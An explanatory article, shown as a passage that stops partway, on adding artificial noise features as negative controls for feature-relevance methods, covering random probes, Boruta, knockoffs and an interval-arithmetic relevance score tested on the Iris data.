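# Artificial features as controls for feature-relevance methods, and why they can look relevant near a decision surface

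## What is an artificial feature, and what can it check?

In machine learning, an artificial feature is an input column that an experimenter adds to a dataset and fills with values unrelated to the classes. Researchers also call it a dummy feature, a random probe or a noise feature. It serves mainly as a control. Many methods score how much each input matters to a classifier, but outside simulated data nobody knows the true scores. With an artificial feature, the experimenter knows in advance that the column cannot help to tell the classes apart. Sinha, Ghosh and Pal (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, describe adding random noise features as a common heuristic in feature selection, the task of choosing which inputs to keep.

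Artificial features sometimes still score above zero. Adam and Likas (2022) saw this for a few flowers in a classic iris dataset in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, and suggested that those flowers might lie close to a decision surface. A decision surface is the border where a classifier's output changes from one answer to another. Judging their suggestion requires a fairly exact understanding of what this border is, what the score measures and what the artificial feature guarantees.

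### A classifier with two features

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a class. The description, called a pattern, is a list of numbers, one for each feature. In a data table, each row is a pattern and each column is a feature, with one more column for the label, which is the pattern's true class.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give an example with two classes and two features, x₁ and x₂. They drew 100 patterns at random for each class, with one class centred on (−1, −1) and the other on (1, 1). Within each class, the features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The plot shows two round clouds that overlap in the middle.

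Many classifiers do not jump straight to a class but first compute a probability p, here the probability that a pattern belongs to the upper-right cloud. It is often easier to work with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal 0 when p is 0.5 and run without limit in both directions. For these two clouds, if the classes are equally common, the formula for the bell curve gives the exact answer. The squared terms cancel and leave

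log-odds = 2x₁ + 2x₂.

A classifier trained on the 200 patterns would come near this formula without hitting it.

The decision surface is the set of all inputs at which the output crosses a chosen threshold. With a threshold of p = 0.5 the log-odds must be 0, so the surface is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 0. A stricter threshold of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39, and the surface moves to the parallel line x₁ + x₂ ≈ 0.69, further into the upper-right cloud. (With three features the surface is a sheet, hence the name.)

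| Pattern (x₁, x₂) | Log-odds | p | Above 0.5? | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 3.0 | 0.953 | yes | yes |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 1.4 | 0.802 | yes | yes, barely |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.646 | yes | no |
| (−1.0, −0.5) | −3.0 | 0.047 | no | no |

The pattern (0.4, 0.3) is far from the 0.5 surface but very close to the 0.8 surface, so whether it counts as "close to a decision surface" depends on the threshold.

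### Scores for one pattern, scores for a whole dataset

A relevance score is local if it concerns one pattern. The most common kind splits a single prediction into contributions, one per feature. For example, the pattern (1.0, 0.5) has log-odds of 3. If we compare it with the point (0, 0), where the log-odds are 0, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 1. If we compare it with (−1, −1), the centre of the other cloud, x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes 3. Both answers are correct. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions. The choice of reference point is one of the assumptions they want researchers to report. Adam and Likas use a different kind of local score, which depends on how much of its range a feature can cover before the classifier's output leaves a chosen interval.

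A global score concerns the model or the dataset as a whole. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) defines feature importance as a set of weights that show how much a measure of quality, or the model's predictions, would change without each feature. In the two-cloud example, the best possible classifier gets about 92% of patterns right with both features and about 84% with only one, so each feature's importance is about 8 percentage points. Because this score is an average over all patterns, a feature that mattered for only three patterns in a thousand would have a global score near zero, even though its local scores for those three might be large.

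### What "no class information" has to mean

Statistical independence from the label, meaning that a feature's values follow the same distribution in every class, is too weak to define an artificial feature. Such a feature can still help separate the classes when combined with another. Guyon and Elisseeff show this with four clumps of patterns at the corners of a square, where opposite corners share a class. Each value of either feature occurs equally often in both classes, so neither feature alone helps predict the class, but the two together separate the classes easily.

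A feature can be independent of the class and still help a classifier if it measures the noise in another feature. Suppose x₁ is a useful signal plus some instrument error, and a second column records only the error. A classifier that subtracts the second column from x₁ gets a cleaner signal and makes fewer mistakes. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor variable. It would make a bad control, because a good classifier ought to use it.

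So an artificial feature a has to be independent of the label y and all the other features x taken together:

P(a, x, y) = P(a) · P(x, y).

Divide both sides by P(a, x), which under this condition equals P(a) · P(x), and the result is

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x).

Once the real features are known, learning the value of *a* does not change the probability of any class, for any pattern. A classifier built from the exact distributions of the two clouds would still use the formula 2x₁ + 2x₂ and give *a* zero weight.

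The second equation alone is not enough to define an artificial feature. An exact duplicate of x₁ satisfies it, because the duplicate adds nothing once x₁ is known. But the duplicate has the same class information as x₁, so a classifier could reasonably rely on it instead.

### Two ways to make one

The simplest way to make an artificial feature is to fill its column with random numbers. Adam and Likas drew theirs uniformly between −1 and 1, the range to which they had scaled the real features. Guyon and Elisseeff describe a study by Bi and colleagues that added three "fake variables" drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The random-number generator doesn't use the labels or the other columns, so the artificial feature is independent of them.

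The other way is to copy a real feature and shuffle the copy, leaving the original column in place. If x₁ takes the values 1.2, 0.3, −0.8 and −1.4 in four rows, the new column might hold −0.8, 1.2, −1.4 and 0.3. This permuted copy has the same mean, spread, extremes and number of distinct values as the real feature, but shuffling separates the values from their original rows. A value can return to its own row by chance, but this hardly matters unless the dataset is very small. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, describes a contest they ran at a machine-learning conference, with artificial features called "probes" hidden in all five datasets. These were also designed to resemble the real features, and were drawn from similar distributions. Probes made up between 30% and 96% of the columns, depending on the dataset.

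Both recipes guarantee independence from the labels only on average, over all the columns they could produce. Any single column will almost always correlate slightly with the labels by chance. With 200 patterns, the typical size of that correlation is about 0.07. It doesn't help predict the labels of new patterns, but a classifier can still learn it because it is trained only on the existing ones.

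In statistics, a "dummy variable" is usually a column of zeros and ones that codes a category, such as 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers. These columns often carry a lot of information about the class and are unrelated to the dummy features discussed here.

### The logic of a negative control

Laboratory scientists routinely include a condition in which they expect no effect. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from building biofilm, a protective coating. Some wells on the plate are a negative control: they get no compound, so the film should grow freely. Others get an antibiotic known to block the film completely, which makes them a positive control. If no film appears in the untreated wells, something other than the compounds is suppressing it and the whole plate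 is suspect. The paper also reports a trial of brain stimulation in which some people who received no stimulation showed a significant change in the accuracy of their responses, which made it harder to attribute similar changes in the other groups to the stimulation.

An artificial feature serves as a negative control, like an untreated well in a lab experiment. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) uses this kind of control to test FeatureSHAP, a method that scores the parts of a prompt. The test injects irrelevant noise into the prompt and checks whether the noise scores close to 0, as it should. It doesn't check the scores of the prompt's original parts, because nobody could tell whether a low score for one of them was correct.

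Epidemiologists have studied what such a control can prove. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions from earlier work by Lipsitch and colleagues. The control must have no causal link to the thing under study, and it must be open to the same biases as the comparison it is meant to check. Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which gave a reason for thinking their control met it.

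The same requirement matters for features. scikit-learn's documentation example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* adds two random columns to a dataset, one numerical and one with only a few categories. It then scores each feature by adding up how well it splits the classes in a set of decision trees. The numerical column ranks among the most important features, far above the categorical one, although both are noise, because the measure favours features with many distinct values. An experimenter who had added only the categorical column would have seen much less of this problem. This is the main argument for permuted copies, which have exactly as many distinct values as the features they imitate.

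A null result does not show that a method is unbiased. Bots and colleagues note that a control can come out null because the study was too small to detect the bias, or because two biases cancelled. They advise researchers to decide beforehand what will count as null. For a relevance score, that means deciding whether it must be exactly zero or only small, and whether one exception in a hundred patterns is acceptable. Artificial features also test only for false alarms. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would pass, and detecting that failure requires a positive control, a feature known to matter.

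A bad result also doesn't show what caused it. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) makes this point about epidemiology, where investigators tend to read a failed control as a sign of hidden confounding, although measurement error or the way people entered the study can produce the same result. With artificial features, the main uncertainty is whether the classifier or the scoring method caused the result.

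### Data, model and method

Three separate questions are easily run together under the word "relevant":

- Data: does the feature carry class information?
- Model: does the trained classifier's output change when the feature's value changes and everything else stays fixed?
- Method: does the scoring method give the feature a score above zero?

Suppose someone adds an artificial feature a, uniform between −1 and 1, to the two clouds and trains a classifier whose log-odds are 1.9x₁ + 2.1x₂ + 0.3a. The feature is irrelevant in the data by construction, but the model uses it, since a can move the log-odds by up to 0.3 in either direction. Whether a method scores a as relevant depends on what the method measures. A local score that splits up the log-odds, with a = 0 as its reference point, will assign 0.3a to the feature, which is nonzero for practically every pattern. A global score that shuffles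 the column in new data and measures the loss of accuracy will be zero on average, because shuffling only replaces one set of random numbers with another. Both scores are correct, since the first measures the feature's effect on the model's output and the second measures its effect on accuracy. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) proves a general result of this kind for its own score, which is zero if the feature is suitably independent in the data and also zero if the model's predictions are suitably independent of it.

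The 2003 contest showed that a classifier can be accurate without discarding features that are meaningless in the data. The winning entry had the lowest error rate, 6.8% averaged over the five datasets, and 47.8% of the features on its list were probes. Another entry by one of the winners used under 5% of the features, of which 2.9% were probes, and had an error rate of 8.2%. Guyon and colleagues concluded that removing meaningless features is not critical to good classification. The lists record only which columns went into the classifiers, not how strongly the outputs moved with the probes.

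A feature's relevance to a model can differ between classifiers trained on the same data. Adam and Likas trained two small neural networks on iris measurements, one with two hidden units and one with eight. In the larger network, sepal length and width had no relevance for recognising *Iris setosa*, and seemed to matter more for *Iris virginica* than they had in the smaller network. Adam and Likas therefore define relevance for a specific trained model. Other researchers want relevance to describe the world behind the data. *Null importance* (2026) goes further by distinguishing functional, conditional and risk-based senses in which a feature can be null, and includes synthetic datasets where a feature is null in one sense but not in another.

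An artificial feature is known to be irrelevant in the data, but the trained classifier may still respond to it. A score above zero can therefore reflect such a response, or the method may have produced the score without one. Methods that satisfy the dummy axiom rule out the second possibility, because the axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. For other methods, one can check directly by holding the real features of a pattern fixed, varying the artificial one over its range, and seeing whether the output changes.

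## How are artificial features used to judge importance scores?

Most researchers who add artificial features compute a single importance score for each feature, rather than examining individual patterns, and compare the real features' scores with the artificial ones'. Some use the artificial features' scores as a cut-off and discard any real feature that doesn't score above it. Others test the scoring method itself by checking that the artificial features, which are noise, rank near the bottom.

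### The random probe method

An importance score of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless feature would score on the same data. Hervé Stoppiglia, Gérard Dreyfus, Rémi Dubois and Yacine Oussar built a selection procedure around this comparison in *Ranking a Random Feature for Variable and Feature Selection*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research's *Special Issue on Variable and Feature Selection* (2003).

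The procedure starts by ranking the real features. It treats each column as a vector x with N components, one per pattern, and the labels, coded as numbers, as another vector y. A column's score is the squared cosine of the angle between the two:

cos²θ = (x · y)² / (|x|² |y|²)

If both vectors have a mean of zero, this score is the squared correlation. The procedure ranks the feature with the highest score first. It then subtracts from the labels, and from every remaining column, the part that points along the chosen column. This step, called Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, leaves only the part of the labels that the first feature could not account for, so an exact duplicate of that feature cannot explain any more of the labels. The procedure then recomputes the cosines, picks the best remaining feature, and repeats these steps.

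Suppose we add a column of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, called a probe. Its vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the labels are. In ν dimensions, its squared cosine with the labels follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (ν − 1)/2, which has a mean of 1/ν. With 100 patterns, a probe therefore scores about 0.01 on average. We don't need to generate a probe, because the beta distribution gives the probability that one exceeds any given score.

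Let qₙ be the chance that the probe would beat the score of the feature ranked n. At that stage N − n + 1 dimensions remain, since each feature already chosen has used up one. The risk Gₙ is the chance that the probe would have ranked above at least one of the first n features:

Gₙ = Gₙ₋₁ + (1 − Gₙ₋₁) · qₙ, with G₀ = 0.

Either the probe has already overtaken an earlier feature, or it has not and overtakes this one. The user chooses a tolerable risk and keeps adding features while Gₙ stays below it. (The paper's summary of the procedure prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its section 3 has it right.)

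Here is an example with 100 patterns and three invented scores:

| Rank n | cos²θ | qₙ | Gₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 8.6% | 11.1% |

A user who accepts a 5% risk of keeping an irrelevant feature keeps the first two features. They drop the third, even though it scores three times the average for noise, because an artificial feature would score at least that high more than 5% of the time.

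Weak features are harder to detect in small samples because chance correlations are larger there. Among 200 useless columns, the strongest correlation with the labels is typically about 0.3 with 100 patterns and about 0.1 with 800. A true feature whose correlation is weaker than this will often rank below some of the useless columns.

The risk Gₙ is limited because it concerns a single probe. By the same arithmetic, the best of 200 useless columns would rank below one fresh probe only about 0.5% of the time, so a risk level of 5% would normally accept it. The level therefore has to depend on the number of candidates.

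### Why one probe is a weak cut-off

Suppose a real feature is uninformative and exchangeable with k artificial features, or probes, meaning that swapping it with any of them would leave the joint distribution of all k + 1 scores unchanged. Each feature is then equally likely to have the highest score, so if ties are impossible, the real feature ranks first with probability 1/(k + 1).

| Probes (k) | Chance that a useless feature beats them all | Expected number that do, out of 100 useless features |
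|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 |
| 19 | 5% | 5 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |

With one probe, the number of useless features that score above it also varies very widely around the average of 50. All 100 features are compared with the same probe, which is equally likely to take any rank from first to last among the 101 columns. There is an 11% chance that at least 90 useless features will score above it.

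*SIGMA* (2026), which uses a language model to invent new features for a data table, still relies on a single probe. It adds one column of Gaussian noise and computes SHAP values, which split each prediction into contributions from the features. Features that score below the noise go into a "weak" group. The grouping only affects how much attention the language model gives each feature, so a mistake does little harm, but the same comparison would be close to useless as a test of whether a feature matters.

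Sinha and colleagues prove the 1/(k + 1) rule for their own method, which compares each real feature with the best of several noise columns over many resampled versions of the data. In two real datasets, one about credit card fraud and one about airline customers, they measured uninformative features beating the best noise column at rates close to 1/(k + 1).

The rule depends on exchangeability, which a column of random numbers doesn't automatically provide. In scikit-learn's Titanic example, the two noise columns received unequal scores. Permuted copies of the feature under test avoid this problem. The proof by Sinha and colleagues covers permuted copies, although their main experiments use Gaussian noise. When they compared the two on five datasets, the number of features selected barely changed. The largest difference they mention was on the fraud data, where permuted copies led to nine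 features and Gaussian noise to six.

Adding probes makes the cut-off stricter for every feature, including the useful ones. On a dataset of speech recordings for diagnosing Parkinson's disease, Sinha and colleagues ended up with just two features, 0.3% of the total. A classifier using those two had a Matthews correlation of 0.15 between its predictions and the true labels, compared with 0.29 for the larger set that Boruta, a rival method, selected. (A value of 1 would be perfect and 0 is guesswork.)

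A cut-off can also use the spread of the probe scores instead of the highest one. Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues (2019), in *FRI*, consider all linear classifiers that perform about as well as the best one, and record the smallest and largest weight that each feature can have among them. Since these classifiers don't have to match the best one exactly, even a useless feature can take some weight. Its score is therefore never exactly zero, and the method needs a cut-off. To set it, Pfannschmidt and colleagues run at least 50 permuted features through the same calculation, and compute an interval that should contain 99.9% of new noise scores. With 50 permuted features, its upper end lies about three and a half standard deviations above the mean noise score. This method needs few probes, but it assumes that the noise scores follow a bell curve, which is hardest to check in the far tail.

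### Boruta and artificial contrasts

Boruta, a widely used feature selection method, extends the random probe idea to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the class. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the patterns. In *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, Kursa and Rudnicki (2010) aim to find every feature relevant to the class, including redundant ones. They measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much accuracy each tree loses. The feature's Z score is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses.

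One round of Boruta goes as follows:

1. Add a permuted copy, called a shadow, of every feature still in the table. If there are fewer than five features, add five shadows anyway.
2. Train a random forest on the real and shadow columns together, and compute all the Z scores.
3. Find the highest Z score among the shadows, and give a "hit" to every real feature that beats it.
4. Confirm features that have collected significantly many hits over the rounds so far, and permanently remove those with significantly few.
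5. Delete the shadows and start again with new ones.

The procedure stops when it has decided on every feature or reached a set number of rounds. Repetition is necessary because both the forest and the shadows vary from round to round. On an ozone dataset with 12 features, Kursa and Rudnicki ran 48 forests, confirmed nine features and rejected three. In one run, a shadow scored higher than two of the confirmed features did in any run, so a decision based on that run alone would have missed those two features. Across all runs, the two weakest confirmed features beat the best shadow about 92% of the time. The strongest rejected feature did so 12.5% of the time, not much more than the 8% to 9% expected under the 1/(k + 1) rule for a useless feature facing ten to twelve shadows.

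However, Boruta tests whether a feature beats the best shadow more or less than half the time, not more or less than 1/(k + 1) of the time, as *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) explains in an application to research funding. This is demanding for a table with hundreds of features. A weak but real feature that beat the best of 500 shadows in 30% of rounds would be doing so 150 times as often as expected by chance, and Boruta would still reject it.

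Repetition also cannot remove errors caused by chance correlations in the dataset, because the shadows change in every round but the real columns and the labels stay the same. If a useless real feature happens to correlate with the labels, it keeps that advantage however many forests Boruta trains. Suppose, for simplicity, that a column's score depends only on its chance correlation and that the number of shadows stays at k. With enough rounds, Boruta will then confirm any useless feature whose score lies above the median score of the best shadow. The probability of this is 1 − 2^(−1/k), or roughly 0.69/k. With 500 useless features and 500 shadows, that is 0.14% per feature, or about 0.7 false confirmations per dataset on average. More rounds don't reduce this number, because only more patterns can show that a correlation was a coincidence.

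Results from Sinha and colleagues suggest that the problem matters in practice. They add their noise columns once and then resample the rows, so a real column that outscores the noise by chance tends to stay ahead in most resamples. In simulations with 1,000 patterns and one to five noise columns, their method kept about 12% to 29% of the noise features, depending on how strongly the features were correlated. Their statistical test treats the resamples as approximately independent, which they acknowledge isn't fully true. However, when they shuffled the labels of five real datasets, the method selected no features.

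In *Feature Selection with Ensembles, Artificial Variables, and Redundancy Elimination* (2009), Tuv, Borisov and colleagues also add a permuted copy of every feature, called an artificial contrast, and train forests on the enlarged table. In each run, they set the cut-off at a high percentile of the artificial scores, which is less sensitive than the maximum to a single artificial feature that scores high by chance. After several runs with fresh permutations, typically 20, they use a paired t-test to check whether a real feature consistently scores above that percentile.

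Tuv and colleagues then use the artificial columns again to remove redundant features. One feature "masks" another if it splits the patterns in nearly the same way and could replace it in the trees. Some masking occurs by chance, so they compute how strongly each important feature appears to mask the artificial columns, and count masking between two real features only when it is significantly stronger than that.

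### The cut-off depends on the classifier

Real and artificial columns go through the same classifier and the same importance measure, so changing the classifier or the measure can change which features pass. The importance measure differs between versions of Boruta. *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data* (2026) notes that the original version measured loss of accuracy, whereas scikit-learn typically scores features by how well they split the classes. This second measure, called impurity importance, credits a feature only for splits that the trees make.

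Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, tested how tree depth affects Boruta, using gene activity in 10,469 tumours of 33 cancer types. The most popular Python version of Boruta recommends trees between 3 and 7 levels deep, but trees without a limit grew to a median depth of 33 on these data. Boruta confirmed 472 genes with a limit of 5 levels and 1,659 without a limit. The top 500 genes from the two settings had an overlap of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.84 between runs with the same setting, so the difference was far larger than random variation. Classifiers using the top 50 genes from the shallow trees had a balanced accuracy, which gives every cancer type equal weight, of 0.809, compared with 0.889 for the top 50 from unlimited trees. The limit made little difference in a smaller problem with five breast cancer subtypes,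 where unlimited trees were only about 12 levels deep.

A feature can also score higher than its shadow for uninteresting reasons, such as differences in sample quality. Chowdhury and Kamal found that, within the same cancer type, about a third of their candidate genes varied with the number of genes detected in the sample, a measure of sample quality. Shuffling a gene's values destroys its connection with sample quality as well as with the class, so comparing the gene with its shadow can't distinguish a biological difference between cancers from a difference in how well the samples were preserved or processed. Removing these genes before running Boruta did not reduce accuracy.

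### Knockoffs keep the correlations

Shuffling also destroys a feature's correlations with the other features. Suppose that x₁ influences the class and that x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no influence of its own. x₂ will still predict the class fairly well, unlike its permuted copy. Comparing the two correctly shows that x₂ carries class information, but not whether x₂ adds anything once x₁ is known.

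*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) addresses this second question with artificial columns called knockoffs, which Barber and Candès had introduced earlier for linear models. The paper calls a feature null if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. Each feature gets one knockoff, built without using the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.

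For features that follow bell curves, this is a condition on correlations. A knockoff must have the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but its correlation with the original itself can be lower. In the example, if both features have a standard deviation of 1 and we treat them alike, the lowest correlation we can achieve between a feature and its knockoff is 0.6:

| New column | Correlation with x₁ | Correlation with x₂ |
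|---|---|---|
| Permuted copy of x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Knockoff of x₂ | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The knockoff of x₂ also predicts the class through its correlation with x₁, so x₂ no longer has an unfair advantage over it. A knockoff is therefore not an artificial feature in the strict sense, because it isn't independent of the real features and can predict the class on its own, although it adds no information about the class once the real features are known.

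Each feature then gets a score W, which can be its importance minus the importance of its knockoff. Candès and colleagues prove that for null features the sign of W behaves like a fair coin flip, independently for each feature. This is the 1/(k + 1) rule with k = 1, so the sign is still weak evidence about any one feature, but the method pools the signs of many features. Null features are as likely to score above +t as below −t, so the number of features below −t estimates how many null features lie above +t. Suppose 40 features score above +t and 3 score below −t. Then about 3 of the 40, or 7.5%, are probably false discoveries. The user picks the lowest t that keeps this estimate under a chosen limit. The version with an exact guarantee adds one to the number below −t, which gives 10% here. The guarantee covers the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected,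 and holds whatever the relationship between features and outcome.

This guarantee requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) describes knockoffs as negative controls whose validity depends entirely on this knowledge. In practice researchers almost always estimate the distribution, and as *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) notes, exact exchangeability is then lost. However, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the false discovery rate rises only in proportion to the errors in estimating how each feature depends on the others.

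Sinha and colleagues compared their own method with knockoffs and Boruta in simulations with 50 features, 20 of which influenced the outcome. Their figures only partly support their claim that their method consistently found more of the real features than the other two. With 500 patterns and no correlation between features, knockoffs found about 76% of the real features, Boruta 68% and the new method 65%. As correlation increased, knockoffs fell to 29% and Boruta to 51%, while the new method stayed almost level. With 3,000 patterns, knockoffs found about as many real features as the new method and kept only about 5% of the noise features.

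Boruta had the most false selections in these tests, up to 39% of the noise features with 1,000 patterns. But the simulation counts a feature as noise if it has no influence of its own, even though such a feature still carries class information when features are correlated. Boruta's stated aim is to find all features that carry class information, so some of the selections counted as false are correct by that standard.

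### Testing a whole method with noise

Artificial features can also test the scoring method itself. Guyon and colleagues set dozens of research groups such a test in the 2003 NIPS contest, without revealing which columns of the five datasets were probes:

| Dataset | Subject | Features | Share that were probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Mass spectrometry | 10,000 | 30% |
| Dexter | Text classification | 20,000 | 50% |
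| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% |
| Gisette | Digit recognition | 5,000 | 30% |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96% |

The share of probes in a contestant's selection had only a small effect on the ranking, breaking ties between entries whose accuracy and number of features were too close to separate them. Guyon and colleagues surveyed 19 leading entrants and found only one group that had added its own random probes to track false selections.

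Madelon is a particularly hard test because no feature is informative by itself. Its data points cluster around the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each corner is randomly assigned to one of two classes. Five columns give the coordinates, 15 are random combinations of those five, and the other 480 are noise. Kursa and Rudnicki later ran Boruta on Madelon, and the method confirmed exactly 20 features and rejected 480. This is a strong result because the test checks for missed features as well as false alarms. However, the noise in Madelon was independent of everything else in the table, and that kind is the easiest to reject.

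Other researchers add random features to existing datasets. Stepišnik and Kocev (2020), in *Oblique Predictive Clustering Trees*, developed decision trees that split the patterns on a weighted combination of features instead of one feature at a time. To score a feature's importance, they take its share of the weights at each split, multiply it by the share of training patterns that reach that split, and add up the results over the tree. To check these scores, they added d random features to a dataset with d features. If most of the original values were zeros, so were most of the random ones.

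Stepišnik and Kocev trained two versions of their method on six datasets, one for each type of prediction task they studied. The random columns did not get high scores, even where there were thousands of them, while the real features had a wide range of scores. They conclude that the scores are meaningful and that the trees are resilient to spurious features. The test supports these two claims only in combination, because both versions penalise large weights during training, which pushes the weights of useless columns towards zero. The low scores may therefore be due more to how the trees learn than to the importance formula. "Not high" is also a looser standard than zero, and they judged it from plots without setting a threshold in advance.

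Simulated data allow a stricter version of the test, because the experimenter also chooses which features are useful. *RoSHAP* (2026) generates 600 patterns with 1,000 features, only 10 of which differ between the classes, and checks how those 10 rank. A single SHAP calculation can miss some of them. Combining the scores from 10 resampled datasets put eight of the 10 among the top 12, but the lowest still ranked 317th. With 990 noise features, a few hundred will outscore a weak real feature by chance.

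### Averages can hide individual patterns

Nearly all of these tests are global. Boruta, artificial contrasts, knockoffs and the doubled datasets each give a feature one score for the whole dataset, so averaging can hide high scores for a few patterns. If an artificial feature had a local score of 0.5 for three of 150 patterns and zero for the rest, its average would be 0.01. It would rank below almost any useful feature, so the scoring method would pass the test.

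Measures based on accuracy can miss such cases. Suppose that shuffling an artificial column changes the classifier's answer for two patterns, one from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right. The accuracy stays the same, so the column's importance is zero, even though both answers depended on it.

*Local MDI+* (2025) uses a random forest to compute importance scores for individual patterns, and tests these local scores on 2,000 simulated patterns with five useful features and five noise features. For each pattern, it looks for a counterfactual, a similar pattern with a different outcome. Matching patterns on their raw values tended to find counterfactuals that were similar in the noise features, while matching them on their local importance scores found ones similar in the useful features, especially the strongest. This shows that the local scores generally emphasise the right features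 across many patterns, but the test does not count how often a noise feature received a high score for a particular pattern.

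## What happened when two artificial features were added to the Iris data?

Adam and Likas scored every feature separately for every flower, so a response confined to a few flowers would still be visible. They used the Iris dataset, which comes from a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher and describes 150 flowers, 50 each of *Iris setosa*, *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica*. Its four features are the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. A straight boundary separates *setosa* from the other two species, which overlap slightly.

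*Evolutionary feature selection for spiking neural network pattern classifiers* (2026) notes that the petal measurements are enough to tell the species apart. Its method kept two of the four features and averaged 94.7% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for a standard network that used all four. So the Iris data already contain real features that a classifier can almost do without.

### Finding the values that keep the output in range

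The method examines one feature of one flower at a time. It holds the flower's other features at their measured values, varies the chosen feature across its whole range, and finds the values that keep the network's output inside a target interval. Adam and Likas call these values active and the others inactive. They mostly looked at the output for the flower's own species and used the target [0.8, 1], so at an active value the network still classifies the flower correctly with fairly high confidence.

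Adam and Likas use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers, because trying a grid of values could miss a narrow stretch between two grid points. For example, adding [a, b] to [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d]. If every step of the network's calculation uses ranges, the final range is guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce.

They combine this with a search procedure called SIVIA (Set Inversion Via Interval Analysis), which Jaulin and Walter introduced in 1993. SIVIA computes the output range for a piece of the feature's range, with three possible results:

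- The output range lies entirely inside the target, so the whole piece is active.
- It lies entirely outside the target, so the whole piece is inactive.
- It lies partly inside, so SIVIA cuts the piece in half and examines each half.

The cutting stops when a piece is shorter than a preset limit, 0.001 in most of the Iris experiments. SIVIA labels any piece still undecided at that point as undefined.

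The two-cloud classifier with log-odds 2x₁ + 2x₂ shows how this works. Fix x₂ at 0.3, let x₁ range from −1 to 1, and use the target [0.8, 1]:

| Piece of x₁'s range | Output p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.20 to 0.93 | cut |
| [−1, 0] | 0.20 to 0.65 | inactive |
| [0, 1] | 0.65 to 0.93 | cut |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.65 to 0.83 | cut |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.83 to 0.93 | active |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.65 to 0.75 | inactive |
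| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.75 to 0.83 | cut |

Further cuts converge on x₁ ≈ 0.393, where p = 0.8. Everything above that value is active and everything below it is inactive, except for one narrow undefined interval around it.

Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule treats the two x's as unrelated and returns [−1, 1]. The same thing happens in a neural network because one feature feeds into several hidden units. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, say that this overestimation severely limits the usefulness of interval arithmetic for verifying networks. In SIVIA, it mainly slows the computation. A range that is too wide can leave a piece undecided, but it can't cause SIVIA to label an inactive piece as active or the reverse, and the overestimate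 shrinks as the pieces get shorter.

Varying one feature at a time also saves computation. Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015) had already applied SIVIA to neural networks in *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity*, but searching the whole input space becomes intolerably slow at around ten features. But each one-feature search covers only a single line through the flower's position, parallel to one axis, so a feature that could change the answer only if another feature changed too would appear to have no effect.

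### The score and its two special rules

The relevance score is the share of the feature's range that is not active:

R = 1 − (length of active values) / (length of the whole range)

R is 0 if every value keeps the output in the target interval, and close to 1 if only a narrow band of values does. In the two-cloud example, the active values run from 0.393 to 1, a length of 0.607 out of 2, so R is about 0.70.

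Adam and Likas analyze the 17th *versicolor* flower using a network with two hidden units. The scaled features run from −1 to 1, so each range has a length of 2.

| Feature | Score R | Length of active values |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.249 | 1.50 |
| Sepal width | 0 | 2.00 |
| Petal length | 0.695 | 0.61 |
| Petal width | 0.210 | 1.58 |

Petal length matters most because the network's output for *versicolor* stays at or above 0.8 for less than a third of the possible petal lengths. Sepal width scores zero because no sepal width in the range brings the output below 0.8. Sepal width may still affect the output, since the score would be zero even if changing it lowered the output from 0.99 to 0.82.

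When the target interval is fixed in advance, a feature's score depends only on the network, the target and the flower's values for the other features. The search covers the feature's whole range whatever the flower's own value is, so two flowers that differ only in sepal width get the same score for sepal width.

The formula needs help when the active set is empty, because it then gives a score of 1 regardless of the reason. Adam and Likas add two rules:

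- If some pieces are undefined, a few isolated values may reach the target without SIVIA being able to resolve them, and the score is 1.
- If no pieces are undefined, no value of the feature reaches the target, and the score is 0.

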